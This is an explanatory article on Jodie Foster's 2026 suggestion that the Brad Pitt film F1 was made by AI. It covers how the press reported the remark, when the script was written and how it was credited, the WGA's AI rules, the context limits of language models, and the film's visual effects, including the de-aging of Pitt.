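# Jodie Foster's suggestion that the film F1 was made with AI

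## What Jodie Foster said about F1

On Tuesday 30 June 2026, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, the American actress and director Jodie Foster said that *F1*, the racing film starring Brad Pitt, "was made by AI". She laughed as she said it, then asked, "Wasn't it?" Her reasons were that the plot had the structure people learn in school and that the actors' lines sounded the way a computer would have written them. *Jodie Foster Says Brad Pitt's 'F1' Seemed Like It Was Made by AI*, Saperstein's article in the trade paper Variety, gave the fullest account of the talk. From 2 July, news sites in the United States, India, Pakistan and Australia repeated the remark, some as a light aside and some as an accusation.

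Most of what people in film now call AI is generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after learning from many examples. A language model is generative AI that writes text. Given the opening of a scene, it calculates how probable each possible next word or part of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT runs on a language model. Visual effects, or VFX, are images that artists make or alter by computer after filming, with or without AI. Heavy use of computers in the images of a film like *F1* would therefore not be evidence about who or what wrote its script, and a language model could write the script of a film that has no effects.

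Foster had complained about ChatGPT before. In January 2026, she told Variety that the chatbot had mistaken the *Freaky Friday* with Jamie Lee Curtis for the original, the 1976 film in which Foster starred, according to ARY News' *Jodie Foster roasts AI for forgetting her* (2026).

### The film and the two speakers

*F1* is an Apple film directed by Joseph Kosinski and written by Ehren Kruger. The racing driver Lewis Hamilton was one of the producers. The Directors Guild of America outlines the story in *Director Joseph Kosinski discusses F1*. Sonny Hayes, Pitt's character, was Formula One's most promising driver until a crash nearly ended his career. About thirty years later, an old friend who owns a struggling team persuades him to return and guide its gifted young rookie. The rookie, played by Damson Idris, becomes his team-mate and rival.

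The film reached American cinemas in the last weekend of June 2025, a year before the talk in Aspen. At least one critic noticed something familiar in the story long before Foster suggested that AI was involved. The reviewer for Michigan Public (2025) found the racing exciting and added that the plot shares "significant DNA" with that of Pixar's cartoon *Cars*.

By the time she spoke, *F1* had taken $634 million worldwide. It was nominated for Oscars for best picture, film editing, visual effects and sound, and won for sound.

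The biography in Marrakech Festival's *Jodie Foster* (2026) records that Foster has acted for more than fifty years and has won two Academy Awards for best actress, for *The Accused* and *The Silence of the Lambs*. She also directs and produces. Her career has made her an experienced judge of scripts, but she based her suggestion on what she had seen on screen. She had no part in making *F1*, and she doesn't cite anyone who did in any of the reports.

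Michael Lynton, the former head of Sony Pictures, interviewed her in a session titled "Who Owns the Future of Hollywood". Many reports give the day only as "Tuesday", which is ambiguous because the festival broadcasts announced by Aspen Public Radio (2026) ran from 23 June to 1 July and included two Tuesdays. Coplan (2026), in *Jodie Foster Assumed Brad Pitt's F1 Was Made with AI*, gives the date as 30 June, which agrees with Variety, which placed the talk in the same week as its own report.

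### What she said, in order

Lynton asked Foster what she thought AI would do to the film business. She first described how computer-generated imagery and digital technology had changed film-making, then called AI "one more giant step forward into changing the industry". In the quotations that reporters printed, she doesn't say where the older computer techniques end and AI begins, which makes the rest of her remarks harder to interpret.

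Lynton then asked whether AI was going to replace actors and writers, which he called the big question. Two versions of Foster's answer were reported. In Saperstein's account, she begins "We do replace people" and then talks about crowd scenes, in which studios copy extras by computer to save money. In the Australian Associated Press version, published in Hunter Valley News' *Jodie Foster is convinced F1 'was made by AI'* (2026), she answers "We're already doing that" and mentions face-swapping, which puts one person's face on another's body on screen. She thought film people could do this better than anyone with an iPhone. She then moves to "movies that are already out there" and names *F1*.

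Both versions may be accurate, since each reporter could have kept a different part of one long answer, but the order of her remarks affects their meaning. If she gave *F1* as an example of AI already replacing actors and writers, the remark comes close to a claim about how the film was made. If it came up while she was "discussing great movies and how Hollywood has changed", as Saperstein writes, it sounds more like a complaint about modern films.

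The agency's order is probably right. Ellerton (2026), in *Jodie Foster*, a later article on the site TheColu.mn, gives the same order. Saperstein opens with *F1*, presumably because it was the news, and never says when in the talk Foster mentioned it. The agency's quotation has an ellipsis between the films "already out there" and *F1*, where Foster must have explained the connection. Ellerton fills the gap with a paraphrase, in which Foster often thinks of existing films that AI "could have" created. That is a weaker claim than that AI did create them. But Ellerton's wording is loose throughout (she has Foster saying "Or perhaps not?" where every other report has "Wasn't it?"), so the paraphrase is weak evidence of what Foster said.

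"I don't say this disparagingly," Foster said first, "how could I?" She pointed out that the film had gone on to make millions. She then said that when she looks at a movie like *F1*, her reaction is that it "was made by AI". She gave her reasons after the laugh and the "Wasn't it?"

Foster cited the plot and the dialogue. She said of the plot that "the structure was exactly the structure that you would learn in school." The actors, she said, say their lines "exactly the way it would be written if a computer was writing", and a computer would write "exactly what would be the right thing for that time". By "that time" she seems to have meant that moment in the story, although Ellerton took it to mean the era. If she meant the moment, this is a fair lay description of a language model, which also produces whatever is likely to come next.

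She also said the people behind *F1* had managed to "dominate the technology to make something big and beautiful", in which, potentially, "a lot of the information comes from other places". This is her hardest remark about the film to interpret, because the "other places" could equally be the older films whose plots screenwriters borrow from or the mass of examples generative AI learns from.

Foster told Lynton that everyone would love film-makers to "dominate AI, and never lose sight of that". By that measure *F1* is a success, a case of people keeping AI under control, which suggests that she meant the disclaimer. Most of her other comments on AI that afternoon were friendly too. She thought it useful for small jobs such as previsualisation (rough moving pictures of a scene, made to plan it before filming), and a film of her own had used it for a dream sequence. Her worry was whether the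 control would last more than a couple of years, or whether the technology would, which is how the Australian agency's editors understood her when they added their own words to the quotation.

### How the remark changed in the retelling

Saperstein wrote that Foster "proposed smilingly" that AI could have made the film, and Variety's headline included the word "seemed". Other outlets dropped both. On the evening of 2 July, the film-industry site TheWrap published *Jodie Foster Is Convinced 'F1' Was Made With AI*. In it, Ray quotes the same sentences as Variety but leaves out the laugh. She writes that Foster made it "clear she believes" the film-makers used AI, and calls the structure and the lines "supposed evidence", which treats the remark as a serious claim even though Foster may have been joking.

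The Australian agency also used "convinced". The Indian site Rediff used the milder "believes" in *Jodie Foster Believes Brad Pitt's 'F1' Was Made With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Pakistan's Geo News ran *Jodie Foster labels 'F1' as an 'AI' movie* (2026). All of these present a question she asked with a laugh as a settled opinion. Another Pakistani outlet, the Express Tribune, stayed closer to what she said in *'F1 was made by AI'* (2026). The headline began with that bare quotation, but the rest quoted her as saying that the film "felt like it was written by a computer", which is only a comparison and is about the script.

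The celebrity site TMZ published the harshest version on 3 July. Its *Jodie Foster Bashes Brad Pitt's 'F1' as 'A.I.'-Manufactured* (2026) describes her words as a "jab" and an "accusation", and a second headline presents her as apologising to Pitt for calling his film "A.I. Slop". Slop is slang for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. Foster did not use the word in any quotation, and "something big and beautiful" means nearly the opposite. TMZ did report, lower down the page, that she meant no offence.

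Some writers changed the subject of the remark as well as its tone. Srivastava's (2026) *Jodie Foster Questions if Brad Pitt's 'F1' Was Made by AI*, on the gossip site Reality Tea, reports "sharp criticisms" of the film's "hyper-polished visuals" and a new online debate about AI in cinematography and editing. Jodie Foster's quoted words contain no complaint about the visuals, camerawork or editing. Megan Foster's (2026) *Jodie Foster Says F1 Movie Was Made by AI*, on the site El-Balad, similarly reports that the actress said the film "looked" AI-made. This error affected the argument that followed. According to Srivastava, fans defended *F1* online by pointing to its technical achievements as the work of skilled film-makers, although Jodie Foster had not criticized its images.

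Coplan, who wrote for the music and film site Consequence, took Foster to be asking whether AI wrote the script. He looked for support in a colleague's review of the film and found that Pitt plays a distorted version of his own star persona, that a single cut skips some twenty laps, and that a company logo is visible in every shot for long stretches. None of these points is about a plot learned at school or lines written by a computer. Coplan grants that such choices "may not be AI per se" and speaks instead of the "AI-ification" of films, by which he means bold action and simple stories at the expense of character. Critics were making that complaint about taste before language models existed.

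"Formulaic" is another word from the press. Rediff and Srivastava both use it, but it does not appear in Foster's quoted remarks. It is a fair enough description of a structure "you would learn in school."

Variety asked Foster, Apple and Kruger for comment. TheWrap also asked Apple's representatives and got no immediate answer. On 3 July Srivastava wrote that neither Pitt nor the film-makers had responded in public, and up to early December 2026 no reply from Foster, Apple or Kruger seems to have appeared. The closest thing to a reply comes from an unnamed source close to Pitt, who says in TMZ's article that *F1* was among the best-received films of the year and the biggest earner of his career. Foster had brought up the film's earnings herself. The source neither confirms nor denies that anyone used AI, and does not mention the script.

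### Four things "made by AI" could mean

People who repeated the remark, and people who objected to it, were often talking about different claims. At least four are possible:

1. A language model wrote the script, or a good part of it.
2. Generative AI produced the film's pictures, where one would expect cameras, actors and sets.
3. The film-makers used AI tools on some of the shots, in the course of ordinary effects work.
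4. The film is so formulaic that a machine might have made it, whoever did.

Foster's words best fit a comparison between the script and a computer's writing. She described lines as they "would be written if a computer was writing", which is not how people usually talk about something they think a computer wrote. She also laughed, and she offered no inside knowledge, only two features of the script that any viewer could notice. Her disclaimer fits this reading too, because calling a film formulaic insults its writer, and she was quick to soften the insult. Ellerton reports that The Hollywood Reporter, another trade paper, understood her in much the same way, as giving an example more than making a claim.

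The next most plausible reading, and the one Coplan chose, is that Foster meant a language model really wrote the script. Both of her reasons are about writing. If the Australian agency has the order right, she was answering a question about whether AI would replace writers and others, and had just said that it was already happening. "Wasn't it?" can also sound like a request for a fact.

Her words give much less support to the idea that AI generated the pictures. "Made" is a broad verb and "big and beautiful" probably refers to what is on the screen, but neither of her reasons concerns images. She could have meant that some shots used AI tools, since the conversation had touched on copied crowds and swapped faces. But she did not connect either technique with *F1*, and if a few such shots were enough for a film to count as "made by AI", the phrase would also apply to her own film, with its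 dream sequence.

The sentence about dominating the technology makes it unsafe to read Foster's remark as a comparison. She said in the past tense, with no "if", that the film-makers "were able to" do this. If nobody used AI, it is hard to see what they dominated. She may have been referring to cameras and digital effects again, since she had mentioned them and AI almost together. She may also not have chosen between the meanings, as people talking on a stage often don't.

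If Foster was only comparing the film to something made with AI, her remark is a judgement of taste that no production record could show to be wrong. The other three readings are claims of fact, and the dates of the screenplay and the methods of the effects crew are evidence for or against them.

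## Who wrote the script of F1, and when

Ehren Kruger was already the screenwriter of the racing film that became *F1* almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 3 December 2021, studios began bidding for the untitled project, with Brad Pitt as star, Joseph Kosinski as director, Jerry Bruckheimer as producer and Kruger as screenwriter. Awards Radar's *Bidding War Erupts Over Brad Pitt, Joseph Kosinski, Lewis Hamilton Racing Film* (2021) names Paramount, MGM, Sony, Universal, Netflix, Apple, Amazon and Disney among the bidders. SlashFilm's *Brad Pitt Racing Project From Producer Jerry Bruckheimer Starts A Bidding War*, also published before ChatGPT's release, approves of the package except for Kruger, "the only red flag", and describes most of his scripts since *The Ring* as disappointing.

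### From pitch to filming

The studios were bidding for a pitch, an outline that film-makers use to sell a film before the script is written. According to Empire's *Apple Nabs Formula One Racing Drama From Brad Pitt And Joseph Kosinski*, Apple was paying around $130–140 million for it, and Kruger still had to write the script. The outline already included the veteran's comeback and the younger team-mate he mentors. When Apple (2022) announced the film on 7 June 2022, it gave much the same premise and named Kruger as the screenwriter.

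Kosinski traces the idea to *Drive to Survive*, the Netflix documentary series about Formula One. The top teams kept the cameras out during its first season, so the series followed the weaker ones, and he liked the idea of a film about a last-place team. He discussed it with Bruckheimer in 2021 while they were finishing *Top Gun: Maverick*, according to the sports and culture site The Ringer. TheWrap's *Joseph Kosinski Talks ‘F1’ Origins, Tech Challenges and Potential Sequel* (2025) says he watched the series in 2022, but that must be a mistake, since studios were already bidding for the film by then. In the same October 2025 article, Kosinski says the story began four years earlier. He says he created Sonny Hayes for Pitt.

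In about April 2022, Kosinski and Bruckheimer took the project to Stefano Domenicali, the head of Formula One. The Ringer reports that the conflict in Kruger's story was to come from within the team, with no outside villain, and that Kosinski thought this was important to Domenicali. The hero, his rivalry with the rookie and the main source of conflict therefore all predate ChatGPT.

The first full draft is harder to date. Kruger could have finished it at any time between the sale of the pitch and the spring of 2023. The latest likely date is 2 May 2023, when the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American screenwriters, went on strike. Its members could return to work on 27 September, after what the law firm DLA Piper (2023) counts as 148 days. Filming began during the strike, at the British Grand Prix at Silverstone in July, so Kruger presumably finished the script for that shoot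 before he had to stop writing. That leaves five months between ChatGPT's release and the strike in which he could have used it on the script.

A week after filming began, the actors went on strike too. Kosinski spent the following months shooting race footage without his stars. "We've made two movies," Bruckheimer said in Film Stories' *Jerry Bruckheimer on Joseph Kosinski’s Formula 1 film* (2024), meaning the racing in 2023 and the "dramatic story", which they were then filming. Most of the dialogue scenes therefore date from 2024, when ChatGPT was more than a year old. Of the two things Foster cites, the basic plot is too old for ChatGPT to have supplied it, but writers could change the dialogue until the actors spoke it, and even afterwards by re-recording lines.

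### The credits

Warner Bros., which distributed the film, credits the story to Kosinski and Kruger and the screenplay to Kruger alone. In the guild's usage, "story" covers the basic narrative and the characters, and "screenplay" covers the individual scenes and the dialogue. The official answer to Foster's suggestion is therefore that Kosinski and Kruger devised the plot and Kruger wrote the dialogue.

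Four more writers have a lesser credit, "Additional Literary Material". They are Jez Butterworth, an English playwright who had co-written the racing film *Ford v Ferrari*; Kara Smith; Aaron Sorkin, who wrote *The Social Network*; and Christopher Storer, who created the television series *The Bear*. The guild introduced this credit on 1 January 2022 for people who do paid writing on a film under its contract but don't earn a writing credit. *Additional Literary Material Credit*, a guide by the guild's eastern branch, WGA East, says that it "is not an authorship credit". It brings no residuals, the payments writers receive when a film is shown again or sold in another form. The guild asks these writers to say that they worked on a film, not that they wrote it.

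The credit gives little information about how the script was written. The guild lists the names alphabetically, so their order doesn't show how much of *F1* Sorkin rewrote. The credit also doesn't record when each person worked. A writer may take the credit under a pseudonym or decline it, so more than four writers could have worked on the script.

Extra writers are common on big films, but audiences rarely learned of them before the guild introduced a credit for them in 2022. The screenwriter John August says that 185 writers who worked on produced films in 2020 received no credit for them. *F1* names six writers, which is good evidence that people did a lot of writing on it, but any of the six could have used a chatbot.

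The absence of AI from the credits isn't evidence of whether it helped write the script, because the guild's current contract doesn't allow a machine to be credited as a writer.

### The research and the rewrites

Much of what is known about Kruger's work on the script comes from the racing driver Lewis Hamilton, who described it to the magazine Esquire. F1i's *Hamilton opens up on crafting ‘authentic’ Brad Pitt F1 film* quotes him as saying that Kruger "did a ton of research", watched many races, went to several and "then went away and wrote up a script". Hamilton talked to him about racing beforehand. When the draft was ready, Hamilton sat with Kruger and "called bullshit" on whatever didn't seem real, such as a crash in which a car hits the wall, flips, lands on its wheels and keeps going.

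Several of Hamilton's corrections altered the story:

- The original script put Sonny's career-ending crash at the last corner in Monaco, where his car went up in flames. Hamilton objected that cars take that corner very slowly. He suggested the real accident that the driver Martin Donnelly survived at Jerez in Spain in 1990, and got Donnelly's permission to use the footage, according to GPblog's *Hamilton lifts the lid on major rewrite in Brad Pitt’s F1 blockbuster* (2025).
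- In the Hungarian race, Sonny falls back and clips another car. Hamilton told Kosinski that this could happen only at Turn 6, The Ringer reports.

Another change came from Luciano Bacheta, a former Formula Two champion who trained the actors and drove as a stunt double. In the script, Sonny's team fitted hard tyres for the last few laps of the final race. Hard tyres last longer but grip less, and Bacheta couldn't see why anyone would want them for such a short run, since "you'd go slower". Kosinski changed the plot so that Sonny's team has the only fresh soft tyres, which gives the underdogs a believable way to win.

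Work on the script continued long after ChatGPT's release. In Speedcafe's *F1 movie to cost a little more after filming hiatus*, from late 2023, Hamilton expects to spend "a day or so" in December going over the script with Kosinski and Bruckheimer. In Las Vegas that November, he had said they could now carry on with the writers. In 2024, Kosinski told the trade site Deadline, in a remark GPFans quoted, that Hamilton joined video calls between races to go through the script "line by line, turn by turn". In CinemaBlend's *It Sounds Like Lewis Hamilton Really Earned His Producer Credit On F1*, Bruckheimer recalls sessions that ran late into the night. In Creative Screenwriting's *Jerry Bruckheimer on “F1”*, he calls the screenplay the hardest part of any film and says his team kept working until *F1* reached cinemas.

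Hamilton, Kosinski and Bruckheimer all produced the film and were promoting it as authentic, so they had a reason to emphasize the care that went into it. But they gave most of these details before Foster spoke, and they weren't defending themselves against a charge of using AI. Their stories are also specific, and Donnelly and Bacheta could contradict them if they were false.

The main weakness of this evidence is that nearly every correction the three describe concerns the racing (gears, tyres, corners and crashes), while Foster complained about the structure and the way the characters talk. None of them describes how Kruger, Sorkin or anyone else arrived at a particular line of dialogue.

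### What a language model could do at the time

When the studios were bidding, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had removed the waiting list for developers about two weeks earlier. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or about 1,500 words of English, including both the user's text and the model's reply.

*F1* lasts 155 minutes. Screenwriters reckon on about a page of script for each minute of film, and 180 words is a reasonable guess for a page, since scripts have wide margins and a lot of white space. That gives:

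- 155 pages × 180 words = 27,900 words
- 27,900 words ÷ 0.75 = 37,200 tokens
- 37,200 tokens ÷ 2,048 = about 18

The script was thus about eighteen times as long as the most text GPT-3 could handle at once. The model could take in about eight and a half pages, so by page 100 it would have had no access to page 1. The estimate is rough, partly because the running time includes several minutes of end credits. But even a script of 120 pages with 150 words each would come to 24,000 tokens, nearly twelve times the limit.

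A patient user could have got round this by asking for an outline, then for one scene at a time, and giving the model a summary of the story so far with each request. The results would have needed a lot of rewriting, because OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could repeat itself, lose coherence and contradict itself over long passages. It is very hard to see why a successful screenwriter with a film to deliver to Apple would have worked that way.

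The limit rose quickly while *F1* was in production:

| Date | The film | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Studios bid for the pitch | GPT-3 handles 2,048 tokens |
| 7 June 2022 | Apple announces the film | |
| 30 November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which handles about 4,000 |
| 14 March 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4, which handles 8,192, or 32,768 in a version for fewer users |
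| 2 May 2023 | The writers' strike begins | |
| 11 May 2023 | | The AI company Anthropic offers a version of its model Claude that handles 100,000 |
| July 2023 | Filming begins at Silverstone | |
| 27 September 2023 | Writers can return to work | |
| 6 November 2023 | | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo, which handles 128,000 |
| 2024 | Kosinski films most of the drama | |

On the day the strike began, even the larger version of GPT-4 could not take in the whole script, an estimated 37,200 tokens. By the end of 2023, two companies offered models that could do so with room to spare. These early limits make it very unlikely that a machine wrote the script of *F1* that went to Silverstone. They are not evidence against machine writing in 2024, and they don't show whether a model could write such a film in 2026. Even in 2021, the limit mattered only for long texts. GPT-3 could easily have handled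 a three-page scene, which comes to about 720 tokens.

### What the writers' contract allowed

The guild's contract with the studios, the Minimum Basic Agreement, had no rules for AI-written scripts until the strike. Under the version agreed in September 2023, AI is not a writer, so text it produces can't be "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts, outlines and other writing that earn a writer pay and credit. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule covers both generative AI and the older kinds of AI that effects artists use.

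Under these terms a studio may still give a writer AI-generated text to work from, but it must tell the writer that AI produced it, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. If Apple had generated a draft about an ageing racing driver in 2024 and hired Kruger to fix it, Apple would have had to tell him that the draft came from AI. It could not have used the existing draft as a reason to pay him less, and the guild would not have counted the draft as source material when deciding the credits. The finished film could then have said "Screenplay by Ehren Kruger", as *F1* does.

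A writer may also choose to use generative AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require it. One writer interviewed in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* called the clause "us being open to the future". He thought AI might one day count as research, though every writer he knew hated it.

These rules came too late for the first script of *F1*. Between ChatGPT's release and the strike, the guild's contract did not require Kruger to ask anyone before using ChatGPT. The rules did apply to guild members who revised the script from late September 2023, so anyone who used a chatbot then without Apple's consent would have broken the contract and had good reason to keep quiet. Using one with consent would have been allowed, but the public might still never have heard of it. The studio has to tell the writer about AI material, and the writer has to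 ask the studio before using AI, but the contract does not require either of them to tell the audience. The contract also entitles the guild to meet each company at least twice a year about its use of generative AI, but those meetings are confidential, according to Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*.

The guild's members approved a new contract on 24 April 2026, by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA (2026) announced. It runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, so it had been in effect for about two months when Foster spoke in Aspen. The trade paper Screen Daily reports that the contract keeps the 2023 protections. The main addition requires studios to give the guild written notice if they license writers' scripts, or the films made from them, to train generative AI. The guild can then ask to discuss payment for the writers, but the contract does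 not guarantee any. According to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, the studios did not want to fix a rate in this round of bargaining. The guild also says it won more information about how studios are using AI.

The new terms came too late to cover the writing of *F1*, but the guild would be told if Apple licensed Kruger's screenplay for AI training now.

A writer could have privately used a chatbot in the later rewrites, for example by pasting in a scene in early 2024, asking for ten versions of a line and keeping one. The film's credits and production dates would be the same either way. Nobody has offered evidence that Kruger or the others did this. Variety asked Kruger for comment and he apparently did not reply, but writers often ignore such requests, so his silence is at most weak evidence that he used one.

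## Where AI was used in the pictures

The makers of *F1* used generative AI to make Brad Pitt look about thirty years younger. Pitt was about sixty during filming, and the story includes an old videotape of his character, Sonny Hayes. The London company Metaphysic de-aged him using a model it trained on footage from *A River Runs Through It*, a 1992 drama starring the young Pitt.

Ryan Tudhope, the film's visual effects supervisor, described the work in a panel discussion with Kosinski. According to The Creative + Tech Orbit's *Making of 'F1'*, his team considered several companies and methods before choosing Metaphysic. The biggest challenge, he said, "was just getting the rights to the footage". The team looked through Pitt's early films and picked one, and Apple then arranged a licence with that film's producers and studio specifically to train an AI model. An early film suited the story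 because Martin Donnelly's crash, the model for Sonny's, happened in 1990, when Pitt was in his mid-twenties.

By "other places", Foster may have meant the examples that AI learns from. The only one anyone has identified for *F1* is *A River Runs Through It*, which Apple had permission to use.

Tudhope said the model "knows what it thinks Brad should look like", compares that with what he does look like, and "gives you the difference". He liked its speed, because the editors soon had a version of the young Sonny to work with.

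### How de-aging works

Metaphysic has explained its method more fully for *Here*, Robert Zemeckis's 2024 film, in which Tom Hanks and Robin Wright play a couple from their teens to old age. Jo Plaete, the company's chief innovation officer, took Pennington (2024), in *Behind the scenes*, through the process. The work on *F1* was presumably similar but smaller, since it involved one actor at one age:

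1. **Collecting the young face.** The company gathers frames from the actor's old films and interviews. It needs many expressions, camera angles and kinds of light, and it can use only what the owners will license.
2. **Training.** A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. A computer feeds it pictures of the face, compares its output with the originals and changes the values slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the network can produce a convincing young face.
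3. **Matching the new shot.** The company trains the network further on the newly filmed shot, so that it picks up the lighting, the surroundings and the actor's expressions there.
4. **Blending.** The software finds the actor's face in each frame and lays the young face over it, at the same angle and with the same expression.
5. **Correction.** The director and effects supervisor send notes, and artists adjust the result shot by shot. On *Here*, the notes included moving a character's gaze closer to the camera and changing the make-up.

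The network has to generate the younger face because no film exists of the young Pitt making exactly the face that the older Pitt makes in a new shot. The best-known design for face-swapping does this with an encoder and two decoders. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers. One decoder learns to rebuild the older face from those numbers, and the other the younger face. Because both faces go through the same encoder, an open mouth or a head turned to the left produces similar numbers at either age. To de-age a shot, artists encode the older face and run the numbers through the decoder for the younger one. Plaete doesn't say whether Metaphysic's networks have this design.

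*Here* needed far more of this than *F1*. *Metaphysic De-Ages Robert Zemeckis' 'Here' Via Generative AI* lists five ages for Hanks, four for Wright and two each for two other actors. If each age had its own model, there were thirteen models. Zemeckis could also watch the young faces on a monitor during filming, with a delay of about a quarter of a second or less. Nobody has reported that Kosinski did the same.

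Metaphysic's chief executive, Tom Graham, says in Fast Company Middle East's *How generative AI got cast in its first Hollywood movie* that the performance in *Here* is "pure Tom Hanks". He has a product to sell, but his claim is mostly accurate, because the expressions come from the actor in the new shot. "Pure" is a little too strong, since Plaete says that his artists can also strengthen an expression or redirect the eyes. A person still acts the scene before the network processes it, which is very different from generating a finished shot from a typed description of Brad Pitt in a racing car.

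There seems to be no published figure for how many shots or seconds of *F1* show the de-aged Pitt. Even a minute of his younger face would be only about 0.6% of the film's running time. The poor picture quality of videotape also makes an artificial face easier to hide.

### What the cameras filmed

Most of the racing began with real cars on real tracks. Pitt and Idris did much of their own driving, in Formula Two cars that Mercedes had modified to look like Formula One cars. The cinematographer, Claudio Miranda, had asked Sony for "a sensor on a stick", and Sony built him a camera small enough to sit in front of a driver without blocking the driver's view. Dillon (2025) reports in *On the Fast Track for F1* that the cars had fifteen camera positions and carried up to four cameras at a time. The crew ended up with an estimated 5,000 hours of racing footage.

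To avoid the danger and expense of real driving, film-makers can put the actor in front of a blue screen and later replace it with a moving background, or surround him with large video screens. Miranda and Kosinski rejected both methods, but they sped up some shots slightly because cars loaded with camera equipment couldn't match Formula One speeds.

The filmmakers also shot footage during the races. Apple built a tiny camera from iPhone technology, and Formula One let the production put it on two of the twenty cars at each race. Elsewhere the film uses footage from the sport's own television cameras.

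This real footage still needed a lot of computer work. *F1* has about 2,500 visual effects shots, which Tudhope calls "pretty equal to a big-budget visual-effects movie" in TheWrap's *How Ryan Tudhope Made the VFX of 'F1' Blend Into the Background*. Five companies spent a year and a half on them, according to Animation Magazine.

The largest job was re-skinning, which means filming a real car and digitally replacing its surface to make it look like another car. The London effects company Framestore made 1,100 to 1,200 of the shots, and VFX Voice's *Framestore Climbs Behind the Wheel for F1* (2025) puts re-skinning at around 80% of the work. If re-skinning also made up roughly 80% of the shots, Framestore re-skinned cars in about 900 of them.

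Television footage was especially hard to match to the rest of *F1* because fast cars look sharp on television and blurred on film. Broadcasters use fast shutter speeds so that viewers can see the cars clearly, whereas a film camera normally keeps its shutter open for half the duration of each frame. At 24 frames a second, that is 1/48 of a second, in which a car going 300 km/h travels about 1.7 metres. Framestore added blur to the broadcast footage so that it would match.

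### One shot from filming to finish

In the Hungarian race, Sonny drives through a trackside sign, hoping the debris will bring out a yellow flag, the signal for drivers to slow down. The production filmed this with a smaller, cheaper Formula Three car that looks like his team's Apex car on screen, as Tudhope explains in befores & afters' *The art of re-skinning* (2025). The production had only six Apex cars and didn't want to damage them.

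Framestore's supervisors describe how they re-skinned cars in general. For a shot like this one, the process would go as follows:

1. The crew films the Formula Three car hitting the sign. The camera operator has something real to follow, and the car throws up real dust and debris.
2. Artists build a digital Apex car. They have Mercedes's design files, and they photograph and scan the real car on a turntable.
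3. Tracking software follows fixed points in the picture from frame to frame. By comparing them with a laser scan of the circuit, it works out where the camera was and then where the car was.
4. Animators add what tracking can't supply, such as the movement of the suspension, the squashing of the tyres and the flexing of the bodywork. They also add a vibration so fast that it happens within a single frame.
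5. A computer calculates what the digital car would look like from the camera's position, including the light on it and the reflections in it.
6. Artists place the digital car over the real one. They paint in any background that the old car hid and the new one doesn't, and they keep as much of the real shadow as they can.

All of these steps are possible with conventional computer graphics. People make the shapes and movements, and the software calculates positions and light from measurements. Unlike generative AI, the software doesn't need to be trained on thousands of other pictures of cars.

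The rival teams' cars show how much of the work is measurement. Their designs are secret, so Framestore's artists had to work out the shapes from photographs that Tudhope took before races. A mistake in the size would also put the car in the wrong place, because:

width in the picture = focal length of the lens × real width ÷ distance

Suppose a car is 2 metres wide and 40 metres away. If the digital model is 5% too wide, at 2.1 metres, the software can match the picture only by placing the model 42 metres away. The artists checked each model by projecting the photographs back onto it and looking from another angle. If the image slid across the surface, they moved a point by perhaps 10 millimetres and tried again.

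### Rain and crashes

The story needed a wet race, but it didn't rain while the crew was at Monza for the Italian Grand Prix. The actors were on strike at the time, and the production couldn't return the next year because of the race calendar and track resurfacing. According to befores & afters' *Breaking down a scene from 'F1'* (2026), Kosinski instead filmed the actors at Silverstone on a rig that sprayed them with water. Framestore then replaced Silverstone with Monza, using pictures from eight cameras on a car driven around the Italian circuit.

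The artists added the rain with fluid simulations, which use equations for forces such as gravity and air resistance to calculate how water moves from one instant to the next. Like generative AI, a simulation can produce spray that no camera filmed, but it uses physics instead of learning from examples. The film's rain is therefore computer-generated but not AI-generated. A person also decided how hard the rain should fall. Hamilton told the artists that nobody could race in that much water on slick tyres, which have no grooves to clear it, and asked them to cut the rain by at least half.

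Joshua's crash in the same race was largely real. The special effects team launched a car off a ramp at 120 mph, and on one attempt it flew well past its target and into the trees. The Las Vegas crash was fully digital, because sending a car into a wire fence at 220 mph in front of packed stands would have been far too dangerous. Tudhope's team studied real accidents from the Indianapolis 500 and Daytona, made previz from them and worked on the sequence for a year. Framestore says in *F1*, its own account of the film, that it used speed and movement data from real crashes to drive its simulations of breaking carbon fibre and flying debris.

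The effects company Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) made the crash that ends Sonny's early career. Sonny remembers it as a VHS tape, and ILM's supervisor, Eric Leven, copied the picture's flaws from his family's old tapes. He estimates that his team replaced about 90% of the car in the shot where it leaves the track. *Building Belief at 200mph* (Benning, 2026) describes this sequence at length without mentioning AI or de-aging, so it isn't clear whether Metaphysic's videotape is part of it.

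### What the published accounts leave out

The people who worked on the film's pictures have reported using generative AI only for the younger Pitt. Framestore describes its digital cars, tracks, rain and crowds in detail without mentioning generative AI. This is moderately good evidence that there was no other large use, because Tudhope spoke openly about Metaphysic and had no obvious reason to hide another one.

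It is unclear whether AI was used in the shots where Kosinski took footage of real Formula One drivers and turned them into Sonny or Joshua, including 31 shots from Apple's small camera. The Creative + Tech Orbit calls this "face replacement", which is also what Metaphysic does, but doesn't say who did it or how. Kosinski says they kept the real driver's head movements and re-skinned him with their own driver's helmet. That sounds like the method used on the cars, and a helmet hides most of a face.

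Lola VFX's role is also unknown. Lola is well known for making actors look younger, often by digital retouching. Animation Magazine lists it among the five companies, while *F1* (Frei, 2026) names only the other four. Lola may have worked on Pitt's face, but it may equally have done something unrelated to age.

Small uses of AI would be the easiest to miss. Framestore's artists used Nuke, a standard program for combining images. Since 2021, Nuke has included a tool that learns a correction from a few frames and applies it to the rest of the shot. Artists can use such tools to trace outlines or remove a camera from the picture. Harrington, one of Framestore's supervisors, mentions using Nuke to recolour reflections and add vibration but doesn't mention machine learning, though an artist would have little reason to tell a magazine about using it to save an hour.

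The sound team had a similar problem to the effects artists, because the actors' Formula Two cars had to sound like Formula One cars. CinemaBlend's *I Just Learned F1 Put Brad Pitt In Damson Idris In F2* attributes the solution to "sound editing trickery". No one on the team seems to have reported using AI for it.

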